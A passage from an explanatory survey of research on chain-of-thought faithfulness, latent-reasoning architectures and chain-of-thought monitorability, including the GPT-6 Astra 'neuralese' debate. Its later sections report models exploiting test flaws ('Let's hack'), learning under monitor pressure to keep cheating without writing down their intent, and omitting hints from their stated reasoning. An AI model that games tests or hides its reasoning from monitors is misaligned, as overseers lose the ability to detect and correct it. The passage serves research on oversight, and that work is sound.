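The result shows that text can help without its apparent meaning, but it doesn't rule out that text sometimes helps through its meaning. When models trained on correct traces solved mazes like those in training, they usually wrote valid traces. On problems longer than any in training, the share of solved mazes with a valid trace fell to about half. The standard for validity is strict, since one wrong line makes a whole trace invalid.

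Members of the same research group draw a much broader conclusion in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025). They suggest thinking of the tokens as additions to the prompt that make a correct answer more likely but don't have to make sense to anyone. They also cite a study in which showing people a model's reasoning made them trust its answers more, even when they were wrong. And they note that when DeepSeek retrained an early version of R1 to write readable English instead of a mixture of English and Chinese, its accuracy fell.

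They also argue that when R1 writes "aha", it has no inner state like the change of mind that usually precedes a person's "aha", because its next forward pass differs from the last only by one extra token. This doesn't follow, because the activations at that position can differ greatly from those a few tokens earlier. In the Python example, an apparent change of mind shows up in the activations and the text together. The evidence from Boppana and colleagues is mixed on whether "aha" reliably marks such a change.

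The maze models may not be much like large language models. Their vocabulary had 944 tokens, and they had not been trained on any English. Levy and colleagues suggested that a model trained on billions of sentences may be biased towards using words in their ordinary senses. Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3 8B, which had already been trained on ordinary text, and reported largely similar results. They acknowledged that its unknown training data makes those results harder to interpret.

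But that experiment trained the model to write irrelevant traces, so it can't show what traces mean when a model develops them in the usual way. A better test is to change the content of a chain and see whether the answer changes to match. In one example, altering the TV percentage had this effect. When He and colleagues shuffled the tokens in Qwen3-32B's chains on maths problems, the chains no longer helped, so an irrelevant or scrambled trace isn't good enough for every model. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that some passages may be readable as reasoning, but they claim that this may be accidental and that users shouldn't rely on it.

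### Hints that the text leaves out

A chain of thought can be necessary and meaningful and still omit something important. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models questions with a biasing feature, such as a suggested answer or worked examples whose answers followed a pattern. The feature changed the models' answers, but their chains of thought didn't mention it. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this design roughly holds the chain constant while the answer changes. If so, the question must be affecting the answer by some route other than the chain.

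Most later tests follow the same plan. Researchers ask a question with and without a hint, keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, and check whether the chain acknowledges the hint. In the best-known version, Chen and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint, such as an answer in what looked like the question's metadata. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains that didn't acknowledge the hint tended to be longer than those that did.

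Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA. All 12 acknowledged hints more often than the 25% and 39% found in the earlier test, but their rates varied widely, with ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash at 39.7% and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale at 89.9%. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) had also found that reasoning models acknowledge hints significantly more often than other models.

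How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Across the 12 models Young tested, the rate was 53.9% for hints that appealed to the user's opinion and 35.5% for those that invited the model to stay consistent with an earlier answer. Young also cites a study of R1 on logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

These percentages are inexact because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Three automatic methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Young found words acknowledging the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, and suggests that models suppress the admission. But they may just leave it out because the answer is short, as they do with most of their reasoning.

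The newest closed models still switch to the answer a hint suggests, though less readily when the hint is wrong. It's hard to tell how often their reasoning mentions using the hint, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users only summaries of the reasoning, which can leave this out even when the original included it.

Planted hints are rather artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for similar failures without them. Models answered questions like "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Occasionally, a model said yes to both or no to both and gave a plausible argument each time. Something other than those arguments, perhaps a general tendency to say "yes", was presumably affecting the answers.

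Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an omission doesn't always make a chain of thought unfaithful. A few sentences can't list everything that influenced a computation spread over billions of parameters, so a chain may be incomplete without being false. In tests on three small models, the usual hint test classed at least 80% of chains as unfaithful because they didn't mention the hint. Replacing those chains with an ellipsis changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one, which suggests that the answer often depended on the written reasoning even when it left out the hint.

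A hint can also affect the answer through a chain of thought that never mentions it. If a professor's suggestion leads a model to write more arguments for option B, those arguments may make it more likely to choose B. Zaman and Srivastava found evidence of this using causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of the hint's effect that passes through the chain from the part that bypasses it. This makes Turpin and colleagues' results weaker evidence that the chains didn't produce the answers, since the bias may have changed the chains in ways that affected the answers without being mentioned.

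Their other argument is less convincing. They sampled many chains for each question and found that one model, Gemma-3-4B, mentioned the professor in at least one of 16 attempts almost 90% of the time. They take this as a sign that the omissions were mostly due to limited space. But if a model mentions a hint in each attempt with probability $p$, the chance of at least one mention in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $k = 16$, a $p$ of 13% gives 89%, yet someone who reads a single chain would find no mention of the hint 87% of the time. Extra attempts also made little difference for hints in metadata or marked with black squares.

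### Clues that take some working out

The hints in these experiments were also very easy to use. A model can take in "the answer is A" within one forward pass, so it doesn't need to write anything about it. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, studied hints that require reasoning to use.

METR's researchers collected maths problems that the models got wrong in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers instead of multiple-choice options, so a lucky guess was unlikely. The researchers then added 131 clues, some of which took several steps to decipher. In one, an email contains a riddle about a donkey that eats 3 inches of a long piece of pasta and has 8 inches left, and a reply gives the target as 4 more than the riddle's answer, so the clue points to 3 + 8 + 4 = 15. A model that answered one of these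 problems correctly had almost certainly used the clue.

METR also measured how well Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B could decipher each clue without writing out any reasoning. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without written reasoning, METR found only three where that reasoning plausibly both left out the main steps and didn't admit to using the clue.

This standard is more relaxed than the one in the earlier hint tests, because the chain of thought only has to show the calculation, even if it misstates where the calculation came from. METR illustrates it with the clue "answer is 7 + 8 \* 2". A chain that attributes multiplying 8 by 2 to a dream, then adds 7 to get 23, passes despite the false source. A chain that attributes the number 23 to divine inspiration fails because it leaves out the calculation. Models didn't reliably meet the stricter standard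 of mentioning the clue, even when the clue was complex.

For someone watching for misbehaviour, the calculation may be enough. METR gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem and the chain but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had used one. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those without. It did almost as well on clues that needed no written reasoning, which the chains often failed to mention. A model tends to look suspicious when it gives the right answer to a very hard problem without solving it, whatever it writes about its sources.

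The test may somewhat overstate how much the models' written reasoning reveals. The models usually ignored the clues, so METR used what it calls a rather unnatural prompt to make them use the clues reliably, and a model told to use a clue has less reason to hide that it did. The results held up when METR made modest attempts to prompt the models to hide their reasoning.

A larger problem is that fewer clues require written reasoning as models improve. GPT-6 Astra can solve, in a single pass, some competition problems that take people half an hour, and it would probably solve the donkey clue easily.

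## Models that feed vectors back instead of words

A standard transformer returns only the sampled token to its first layer after processing a position. Some researchers consider this wasteful and have built models that do more computation on vectors before producing text. In one design, called continuous thought, the vector from the top layer replaces a word as the model's next input. In the other, called recurrent depth, the model runs some of its layers several times before it writes each word. People call both designs latent reasoning, but they leave very different amounts of text for a person to read.

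### Continuous thought

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, called their version Coconut. Let $e(x)$ be the vector that the model's table holds for token $x$, and let $z_t$ be the normalised top-layer vector at position $t$. Ordinarily, the program uses $z_t$ to sample a token $x_{t+1}$, and the next input is

$$u_{t+1} = e(x_{t+1})$$

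In Coconut, a marker after the question switches this off, and from then on the next input is simply

$$u_{t+1} = z_t$$

A second marker switches sampling back on, and the model writes its answer in words. With six continuous thoughts, the model therefore makes six more passes through all its layers, each building on the last, without writing any text.

These models are hard to train because nobody knows what the right vectors are. Hao and colleagues started from problems with written solutions and removed the solution steps in stages. The model first learned to write every step, then all but the first, with one or two continuous thoughts in its place, then all but the first two, until only the answer remained. At each stage, training scored only the remaining text, so the thoughts were trained to make that text easier to predict and didn't have to encode the steps they replaced.

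The experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The tests included school maths problems (GSM8K) and ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about made-up categories. A typical ProsQA puzzle lists facts such as "every blip is a zorn" and "every blip is a fosk", then asks which of two categories something belongs to. Many of the facts don't lead to the answer.

| | School maths | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
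| Answering at once | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Continuous thoughts | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same staged training, with pause tokens in place of thoughts | 24.1% | 96.6% |

Continuous thoughts scored lower than written steps on maths and much higher on ProsQA, and in both cases the model needed about a third as many steps or fewer. But pause tokens, in the last row, did almost as well on ProsQA, even though, like other filler, they can't carry a result back to the first layer. Most of the gain on ProsQA therefore seems to come from the staged training. On maths, feeding the vectors back added about ten points.

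The model also still needed written reasoning during training. When Hao and colleagues skipped the stages and trained it on continuous thoughts from the start, it scored 14.4% on maths, slightly worse than answering immediately.

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, replaced the stages with a single round of training in which one model plays two roles. As the teacher, it learns to write out the solution. As the student, it produces six continuous thoughts and then the answer. Training minimises a weighted sum of three errors:

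$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{student}} + \gamma\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{\ell=1}^{M}\big|h^{\text{teacher}}_\ell - h^{\text{student}}_\ell\big|$$

The first two terms measure how badly each role predicts its text. The third pulls the student's activations towards the teacher's at all $M$ layers, but only at the colon in "The answer is:". By that point the teacher has processed a full solution, so the student has to reach a similar state without one. Shen and colleagues left the last step out of the teacher's solution because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from it.

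On school maths, CODI scored 43.7% with GPT-2, against 44.1% for written steps, and was about 2.7 times as fast. With a Llama model of a billion parameters, it fell further behind, at 55.6% against 61.6%. Coconut did much worse on the larger model, scoring 35.7% against 59.4% for written steps when Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) repeated the experiments in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* Coconut's lead on ProsQA also shrank to 2.4 points, because the larger model could solve most of the puzzles in writing.

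These comparisons also somewhat favor continuous thought, because the written solutions were short strings of equations, about 25 to 30 tokens long. The best reasoning models often write thousands of tokens, and none of these results shows that six vectors, or even six hundred, could replace a chain of that length.

### Recurrent depth

A looped transformer, or model with recurrent depth, reuses its layers. The idea dates back to the Universal Transformer of 2018. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained the largest early example, with 3.5 billion parameters. It has two opening layers $P$, a core $R$ of four layers, and two closing layers $C$. For a text $x$ and $r$ loops, it computes

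$$e = P(x), \qquad s_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

The initial state $s_0$ is a set of random numbers. Each loop combines the current state with $e$, the processed text. After the last loop, the closing layers turn the state into probabilities for the next token. With 32 loops, the model applies its eight layers a total of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 times.

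Starting from random numbers and supplying the text again at every loop works like an old method for finding square roots. To find √2, the method starts from any positive guess $s$ and repeatedly replaces it with the average of $s$ and $2/s$. A guess of 1 gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. The starting guess hardly matters, but every step needs the 2, because the 2 determines which root the method finds.

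Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random during training, with an average of about 32, so the model would work with any number. This training needs only ordinary text, not worked solutions. But in one failed run, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, and 32 loops did no better than one.

In the successful run, more loops helped on two sets of school science questions with four options each.

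| Loops | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9% | 24.1% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 23.0% |
| 8 | 66.1% | 32.5% |
| 16 | 68.4% | 34.4% |
| 32 | 69.9% | 38.2% |

On school maths, where the looped model also wrote out its working, it solved none of the problems with one loop and 42.1% with 32 loops, under the more lenient marking. OLMo-2, an ordinary open model with 7 billion parameters, solved 66.2%. OLMo-2 also beat the looped model on the science questions, by 13 and 19 points. But it was trained on five times as much text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the looped design.

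The researchers' own control doesn't isolate the effect of looping either. At an early point in training, the looped model scored 10.2% on school maths and a twin without loops scored 2.2%. But the twin ran the core only once per token, so it used far less computation. Per token, the looped model used nearly as much computation in training as an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters would. The relevant comparison is with a conventional model that takes the same amount of computation to run. Raschka describes a September 2026 study, *SMELT*, that made this comparison with models that run their middle layers twice. It estimated that looping reaches the same quality with 6.8% to 18% less training computation, a useful but modest saving.

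Looping seems to help more with reasoning than with knowledge, which makes sense because it adds computation but no parameters to store facts in. When Geiping and colleagues included a relevant fact with each question in a science quiz, the looped model gained 11 points and OLMo-2 gained 7.

The two designs also use different resources. Each continuous thought takes up a position in the text, whereas looping adds none, as *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) notes. But *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each loop is another full pass through the shared layers, so more loops mean a longer wait, and more memory if the model stores separate states for each loop. Developers have therefore tended to use only a few loops. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice, and ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times.

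### Several paths in one vector

The most striking claim for continuous thought is that one vector can follow several lines of reasoning at once. According to *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a written chain, by contrast, commits to one option at each step, which keeps the computation precise but makes an early mistake damaging. "Superposition" here means holding several candidate steps in one vector, not storing many features in few dimensions.

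Hao and colleagues based the claim on the probabilities Coconut gave to possible next words when they interrupted it. One puzzle had four possible first steps. After one continuous thought, the model gave the highest probability, 0.33, to a category called "lempus". After a second, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which follows from a different first step, "grimpus". They concluded that the model had kept both options open and was doing something like a breadth-first search, which explores all paths one step at a time. This evidence is suggestive at best, because an ordinary model also spreads its probability over several next words, and that doesn't mean it is working out where each would lead.

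Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, showed that such a search is at least possible. Take a map of one-way streets that run from A to B, A to C, B to D, C to E, and G to H. The question is whether E or H can be reached from A. Give each place its own vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others. In their construction, each continuous thought is the sum of every place reached so far, scaled back to length 1:

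| Thought | Places reached | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | $A$ |
| 1 | A, B, C | $(A+B+C)/\sqrt{3}$ |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | $(A+B+C+D+E)/\sqrt{5}$ |

To answer, the model takes the dot product of the last thought with each candidate. The result is $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45, for E and 0 for H, so the model answers E. A written chain that went from A to B would have reached a dead end at D and had to go back.

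Two layers are enough to compute the next thought from the current one. The first layer copies the start and end of each street onto a single position. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every street whose start it already contains and adds their ends to itself. The feed-forward step then removes noise and makes the weights equal again.

Zhu and colleagues prove that this takes about as many thoughts as the longest route on the map. With the best known method for a written chain, the number of steps grows with the square of the number of places, but they list whether writing needs that many as an open problem. The proof also uses vectors wide enough to give every token in the vocabulary a separate direction. If the directions overlapped too much, the model could no longer identify which places a long sum contained.

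They then trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA puzzles with three or four steps. It solved nearly all of them with continuous thoughts and about 75% with written steps, where guessing gives 50%. A 12-layer model that wrote its steps got only 83%. The two-layer model's thoughts were more similar to the vectors of reachable categories than to those of unreachable ones, even though it was trained on only one correct path per puzzle. This is much better evidence than the interrupted puzzle, because it matches a mechanism they had worked out in advance.

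### When the search collapses

A two-layer model trained only on these puzzles is very different from a language model. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) tested for the same search in three settings and found it only in small models trained from scratch.

One setting was Soft Thinking, a method that needs no training. Instead of sampling a token, the program feeds in an average of the token vectors, weighted by their probabilities:

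$$u_{t+1} = \sum_k p_k\, e(k)$$

In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, replacing this mixture with the vector of its most likely token barely changed the activations. The two versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. This is partly because the model usually gave one token nearly all the probability, so there was hardly any mixture to replace. When the probability was more spread out, it was often split between two kinds of bracket or two prepositions, not between different lines of reasoning.

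To test a real mixture, the researchers fed a smaller Qwen model equal-weight averages of several random tokens. By the last layers, the logit lens again showed one token as clearly the most likely. This didn't happen in a copy of the model with random parameters, so training on next-word prediction must be responsible. But the lens can only show words, so the middle layers might still hold alternatives in a form it can't show.

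In the second setting, GPT-2 was fine-tuned on ProsQA with Coconut's staged training. It solved 99.0% of the puzzles with six continuous thoughts and 96.6% with none. The final answer was already the most likely category before the first thought and remained so throughout. By contrast, a model that wrote out its steps favoured each intermediate category in turn. The fine-tuned model had apparently learned to solve the puzzle while reading it, and the thoughts mostly carried the answer forward.

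The results for models trained from scratch depended on how many layers they had.

| | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With continuous thoughts | 94.5% | 96.2% | 80.7% | 61.6% |
| Without | 13.8% | 16.0% | 62.8% | 63.0% |

The two shallow models needed the vectors they fed back, and those vectors gave weight to both the correct next step and competing steps. The deeper models did not show this pattern. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that a model with enough layers learns a shortcut instead.

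The low scores without thoughts somewhat exaggerate how much the thoughts help. Guessing between the two candidates would score about 50%, so a model that scores 13.8% must usually be naming neither. In training, these models had learned to name the first category on the path after one thought, the second after two, and so on. With no thoughts, a model may be naming a category from early in the path.

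Models can therefore search in parallel within one vector, but so far researchers have found good evidence of this only in models too shallow to solve the puzzle any other way. The trend in the table suggests that large language models, which have far more layers, are less likely to search this way. But the models in the table also got worse overall as they got deeper, so the trend may instead reflect a training method that doesn't suit deep models.

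### Whether the thoughts do any work

The same doubt applies to continuous thoughts in general. A model may produce them without using them, just as it may write out reasoning that doesn't affect its answer.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested this by stopping Coconut and CODI early. On ProsQA and a similar set of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no continuous thoughts as with all six. Models that wrote out their steps needed 47% to 98% of those steps before their answers settled. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained models to answer at once, after continuous thoughts, or after written steps. Each model learned all three modes from the same data, so any difference had to come from the mode itself. On the logic puzzles, continuous thoughts added at most 0.4 points over answering at once, which confirms what experiments with pause tokens had suggested two years earlier.

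On school maths problems, however, the models did need some of their thoughts, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe could often tell what those thoughts contained. One problem asks how long Carmen spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. When they decoded Coconut's thoughts into tokens, the top token was 30 for one thought, 40 for a later one and 70 for another, which are the steps a person would write. Across the models, they found a complete correct solution in 65% to 93% of the problems that a model got right, but in only 24% to 36% of those it got wrong.

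That method is fairly lenient because it accepts any of the ten most likely tokens and counts numbers from the question as part of the solution. But it found solutions to other problems only 2% to 8% of the time, so leniency can't explain most of the matches. A stricter test changed a number in the question and checked whether the decoded step changed to match. For instance, if Carmen solves 4 crosswords, the 30 should become 40. For Coconut on GPT-2, every step of a solution passed at least one of three such checks in 93% of the correct answers, and all three in 67%.

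So on the one task where these models clearly need continuous thoughts, the thoughts look like a compressed version of ordinary written reasoning, not reasoning that has no equivalent in words. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that this may be because the training relied on written solutions. A model that learned to reason in vectors from the beginning might not use human steps.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, traced the steps more closely in a tiny CODI model with three layers. Its task was to read some numbers and apply one rule repeatedly:

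$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

"Mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. With inputs 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate result is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13. The next step gives 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, so the answer is 16.

In this short version, the intermediate result could be read from all six thoughts. To find out whether the model used it, Liang and Pan changed the second input, which led to a wrong answer, and then copied in activations from the correct run. Copying them at the marker just before the first thought restored every answer. Copying them at the first thought restored about 80%, and at the second about 70% in the earlier layers. Copying them at later thoughts restored none. The last input went straight from the question to the answer. The model therefore needed only the early thoughts, and finding the intermediate result in the sixth with a probe would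 have been misleading evidence that the sixth thought mattered.

With four or more steps, the model no longer went through every intermediate result, and only the last one or two were readable. Liang and Pan explain this by how much the model can forget and still answer correctly. If the modulus is 50 and the next input is 10, a running result of 3 gives 31, and so does a result of 8, because 81 leaves a remainder of 31. Because different results can merge like this, the model often needs only the most recent steps. When the modulus is a prime number such as 53, multiplying by anything except zero never merges two results, so the model has to keep track of every step. In that case, its accuracy fell and fewer steps were readable.

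This result is discouraging for continuous thought, which should help most on long chains of dependent steps. But the model had only three layers and used six thoughts, so the result is weak evidence about what a large model could learn.

*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) describes a much larger model, with 14 billion parameters, that plays chess. The model first learned to explain its moves under five headings, such as threats and captures. Training then replaced the written sections with continuous thoughts in stages. During reinforcement learning, which rewarded both legal moves and good ones, the share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61%, but the quality of the moves didn't improve.

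Kshirsagar then interfered with the thoughts. Replacing them all with one fixed vector, which contained nothing about the position on the board, made no measurable difference, and neither did adding random noise. Removing them made performance slightly worse. Only replacing them with zeros did serious harm, reducing legal moves to 9%, probably because the zeros disrupted the network rather than because information was lost.

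Kshirsagar concludes that the improvement is in the model's weights and that the model doesn't use the thoughts as a scratchpad. The fixed-vector result is strong evidence for this in this model, but it doesn't show that training on continuous thoughts always works this way. A model that makes illegal moves 39% of the time isn't calculating much, and the five-part explanations may not have helped it choose a move even when it wrote them out in words.

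Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, propose a general standard for tests like these. They require four properties of a thought $T$ that is supposed to replace some written reasoning:

- **Causality.** The model continues in the same way after the thought as after the text it replaces.
- **Minimality.** The thought keeps what the answer needs and drops the rest of the question.
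- **Separability.** Questions with different answers lead to thoughts that can be told apart.
- **Stability.** The thought doesn't depend on wording, and it keeps track of how likely each answer is.

They measure causality by how much of the text's effect the thought recovers:

$$R(T) = 1 - \frac{\text{KL}(T)}{\text{KL}(\varnothing)}$$

Here $\text{KL}(T)$ is the gap between the model's predictions after the text and after the thought, and $\text{KL}(\varnothing)$ is the gap if the model gets neither. If the gap is 2 with nothing and 0.5 with the thought, the thought recovers 75%.

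None of the six methods had all four properties. The three that need no training failed on all four, while the three trained methods generally did better as substitutes for the text. Testing for these properties is useful because two methods with similar accuracy can differ in what their thoughts contain. But causality is an odd requirement for a method meant to improve on text, because a thought that led the model to the right answer where the written steps had led it to a wrong one would count as a failure.

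### GPT-6 Astra and the factor of two

These designs became a public issue in September 2026. On 1 September, about two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the news site *The Information* reported that the model used recurrent depth, citing an anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes the reaction. Safety researchers had long feared that competition would push developers towards "neuralese", an informal name for information that a network passes along in its own vectors, which people can't read directly. Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

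OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the computation in the company's current models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He blamed "confused reporting" and said that OpenAI cared deeply about being able to monitor written reasoning. Pachocki neither confirmed nor denied that Astra loops its layers, and when Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred back to Pachocki's reply. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses some looping, but notes that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit Pachocki's statement. Raschka also suspects that better training explains more of Astra's success than looping does.

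Astra's opaque serial depth matters more than whether it loops. This depth is the length of the longest computation it can do without passing through something readable. Running all of a model's layers twice before each token roughly doubles it, while 500 consecutive continuous thoughts multiply it by about 500. A looped model can do more computation before each token, but it still has to write that token before moving on to the next. Geiping and colleagues' looped model, for example, wrote out its working on school maths.

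If Pachocki's figure counts all the layers of work between one written token and the next, Astra can't be replacing long stretches of its reasoning with continuous thoughts. But Astra may still do a lot of reasoning before each token, because a limit on depth doesn't limit how well a model uses that depth. Astra's scores without written reasoning are far higher than those of earlier models.

The two designs are also less distinct than this suggests. To save memory, Geiping and colleagues let the loops share a limited number of slots for the states that later positions read. With 16 slots, loop 17 overwrites the state from loop 1. At the next position, loop 1 then reads a result from loop 17, which gives the model the downward path that a standard transformer lacks. They also tried starting each token's loops from the previous token's final state instead of from random numbers, and the model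 needed one or two fewer loops. Both versions still write words, but they can also pass results from late loops to early ones without writing them down, and someone reading a normal-looking chain of thought could not tell this from the text alone.

Some researchers object even to a small amount of looping. According to Hashim, they want a norm that no developer gives up any ability to monitor a model to improve performance, and they think OpenAI has broken it. Pachocki agreed that this ability is fragile and getting worse, but attributed the decline to causes unrelated to architecture.

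## What can be learned from reading the written reasoning

Pachocki called monitorability fragile. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. The monitor is usually another language model that reads the chain of thought, and it might have to predict whether the first model cheated on a coding test or relied on a hint. A better monitor can make better predictions from the same text, so monitorability depends on the reader as well as the model. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also includes what an observer can learn from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence.

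Faithfulness is different from monitorability. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The text isn't completely faithful, because it leaves out part of the computation, but a monitor that can work out 2 × 2 can still follow it. A model could also record every step accurately in a code the monitor can't read, and the monitor would learn nothing. So monitoring can fail because the information is missing or because the monitor can't understand it. Guan and colleagues consider complete faithfulness too strict a requirement, and hard or even impossible to measure. They care about it only as far as it affects monitorability.

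### The argument for reading chains of thought

Korbak and colleagues, a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, made the best-known case for monitoring written reasoning. It comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The most severe harms that an AI system could cause involve hard tasks, which need long chains of dependent steps.
2. In a standard transformer, any long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the written text.
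3. The text keeps roughly its ordinary meaning.
4. So someone who reads the text can see at least some of the reasoning behind the most severe harms.

The first premise is plausible for the cases they have in mind, such as sabotage or a model copying its own weights to an outside server, because both require planning ahead and avoiding detection. But Korbak and colleagues call it an open question whether the most serious harms in general require difficult reasoning. A model that already has permission to manage a company's database could delete it with one command. As people give models more access, causing serious harm may take fewer steps.

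The second premise follows from the transformer's architecture, but it doesn't specify how long is "long enough". According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, AISI's latest estimate is that GPT-6 Astra can solve maths problems without written working that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from 6 minutes for earlier models. As this figure rises, the premise stays true of a standard transformer but covers fewer tasks.

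The written reasoning doesn't cover every thought that goes into a task. Suppose an agent has to check a thousand invoices and decides to overlook one. The checking may need pages of text, but the decision might take a single step, which the model could do in its activations. Korbak and colleagues accept that even on a hard task, the written reasoning could look harmless while the incriminating part stays hidden. This is why the conclusion is limited to "some of the reasoning".

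### Having to write and tending to write

Korbak and colleagues distinguish reasoning that a model has to write down to do a task from reasoning that it merely tends to write down. Much of the practical success of monitoring may come from the second kind. For example, models that exploit a flaw in a test often announce it in their chain of thought, with phrases such as "Let's hack". Deciding to cheat surely doesn't require a long chain of dependent steps, so these models could probably have left the phrase out. Korbak and colleagues say it's unclear how much of the success comes from each kind.

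A phrase like "Let's hack" in the written reasoning is useful to a monitor even if the model didn't need to write it. But the absence of such phrases is reassuring only when the model could not have misbehaved without writing its plan down. If the model merely tends to write its plans down, a monitor can catch misbehaviour but can't provide strong evidence that the model is safe. Training can also change this tendency more easily than it can change a limit on what the model can compute.

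### Whether the text stays legible

Korbak and colleagues, like Levy and colleagues, expect a model trained on human text to keep using words in their ordinary senses. Reinforcement learning could weaken this tendency because it rewards correct answers whether or not anyone can read the steps. The maze experiments showed that small transformers can do well with irrelevant traces, and earlier research found that language models can drift away from legible English when training rewards only outcomes.

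Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, provide some indirect evidence on how legible current reasoning is. They had a language model rate the chains of thought of GPT-OSS-120B from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output) and for legibility (whether a person could understand it without help). Their overall score is

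$$M = \sqrt{\text{coverage} \times \text{legibility}}$$

On graduate-level science questions, $M$ averaged 3.79. Coverage can't exceed 4, so average legibility must have been at least 3.79² ÷ 4, or about 3.6. By the same calculation, it was at least 3.7 on competition maths and 3.9 on a broad set of exam questions.

That is quite high, but the judge was a language model, which may find some text easier to read than a person would. GPT-OSS is also well behind the best models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions no evidence that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text. Models could still be using a code that nobody has noticed, but so far missing information seems to be a bigger problem than illegible information.

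Training can make a model leave information out of its written reasoning. In 2025, *CoT Monitoring* reported that penalising a model during training for reasoning that a monitor had flagged improved its behaviour if the pressure was light, but too much pressure taught the model to keep cheating without writing down its intentions. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found a milder version of the same problem when the monitor saw only the final output. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. And because safe-looking reasoning tends to lead to safe-looking answers, rewarding the answers also reinforces that reasoning.

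OpenAI tries to avoid grading chains of thought for this reason, but it has graded some by accident. It investigated and concluded that the mistake probably hadn't had much effect. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* largely agreed, and said that OpenAI's evidence had removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused about deploying the affected models.

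### Three kinds of test

To find out whether monitorability is rising or falling, researchers need a way to measure it. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, from December 2025, introduced 13 evaluations of three types:

- **Intervention tests** change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning why the behaviour changed.
- **Process tests** use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that requires one of two theorems. The monitor has to identify which one the model used.
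- **Outcome-property tests** use a property of the output that researchers can check independently, such as whether a program cheats. The monitor has to predict it.

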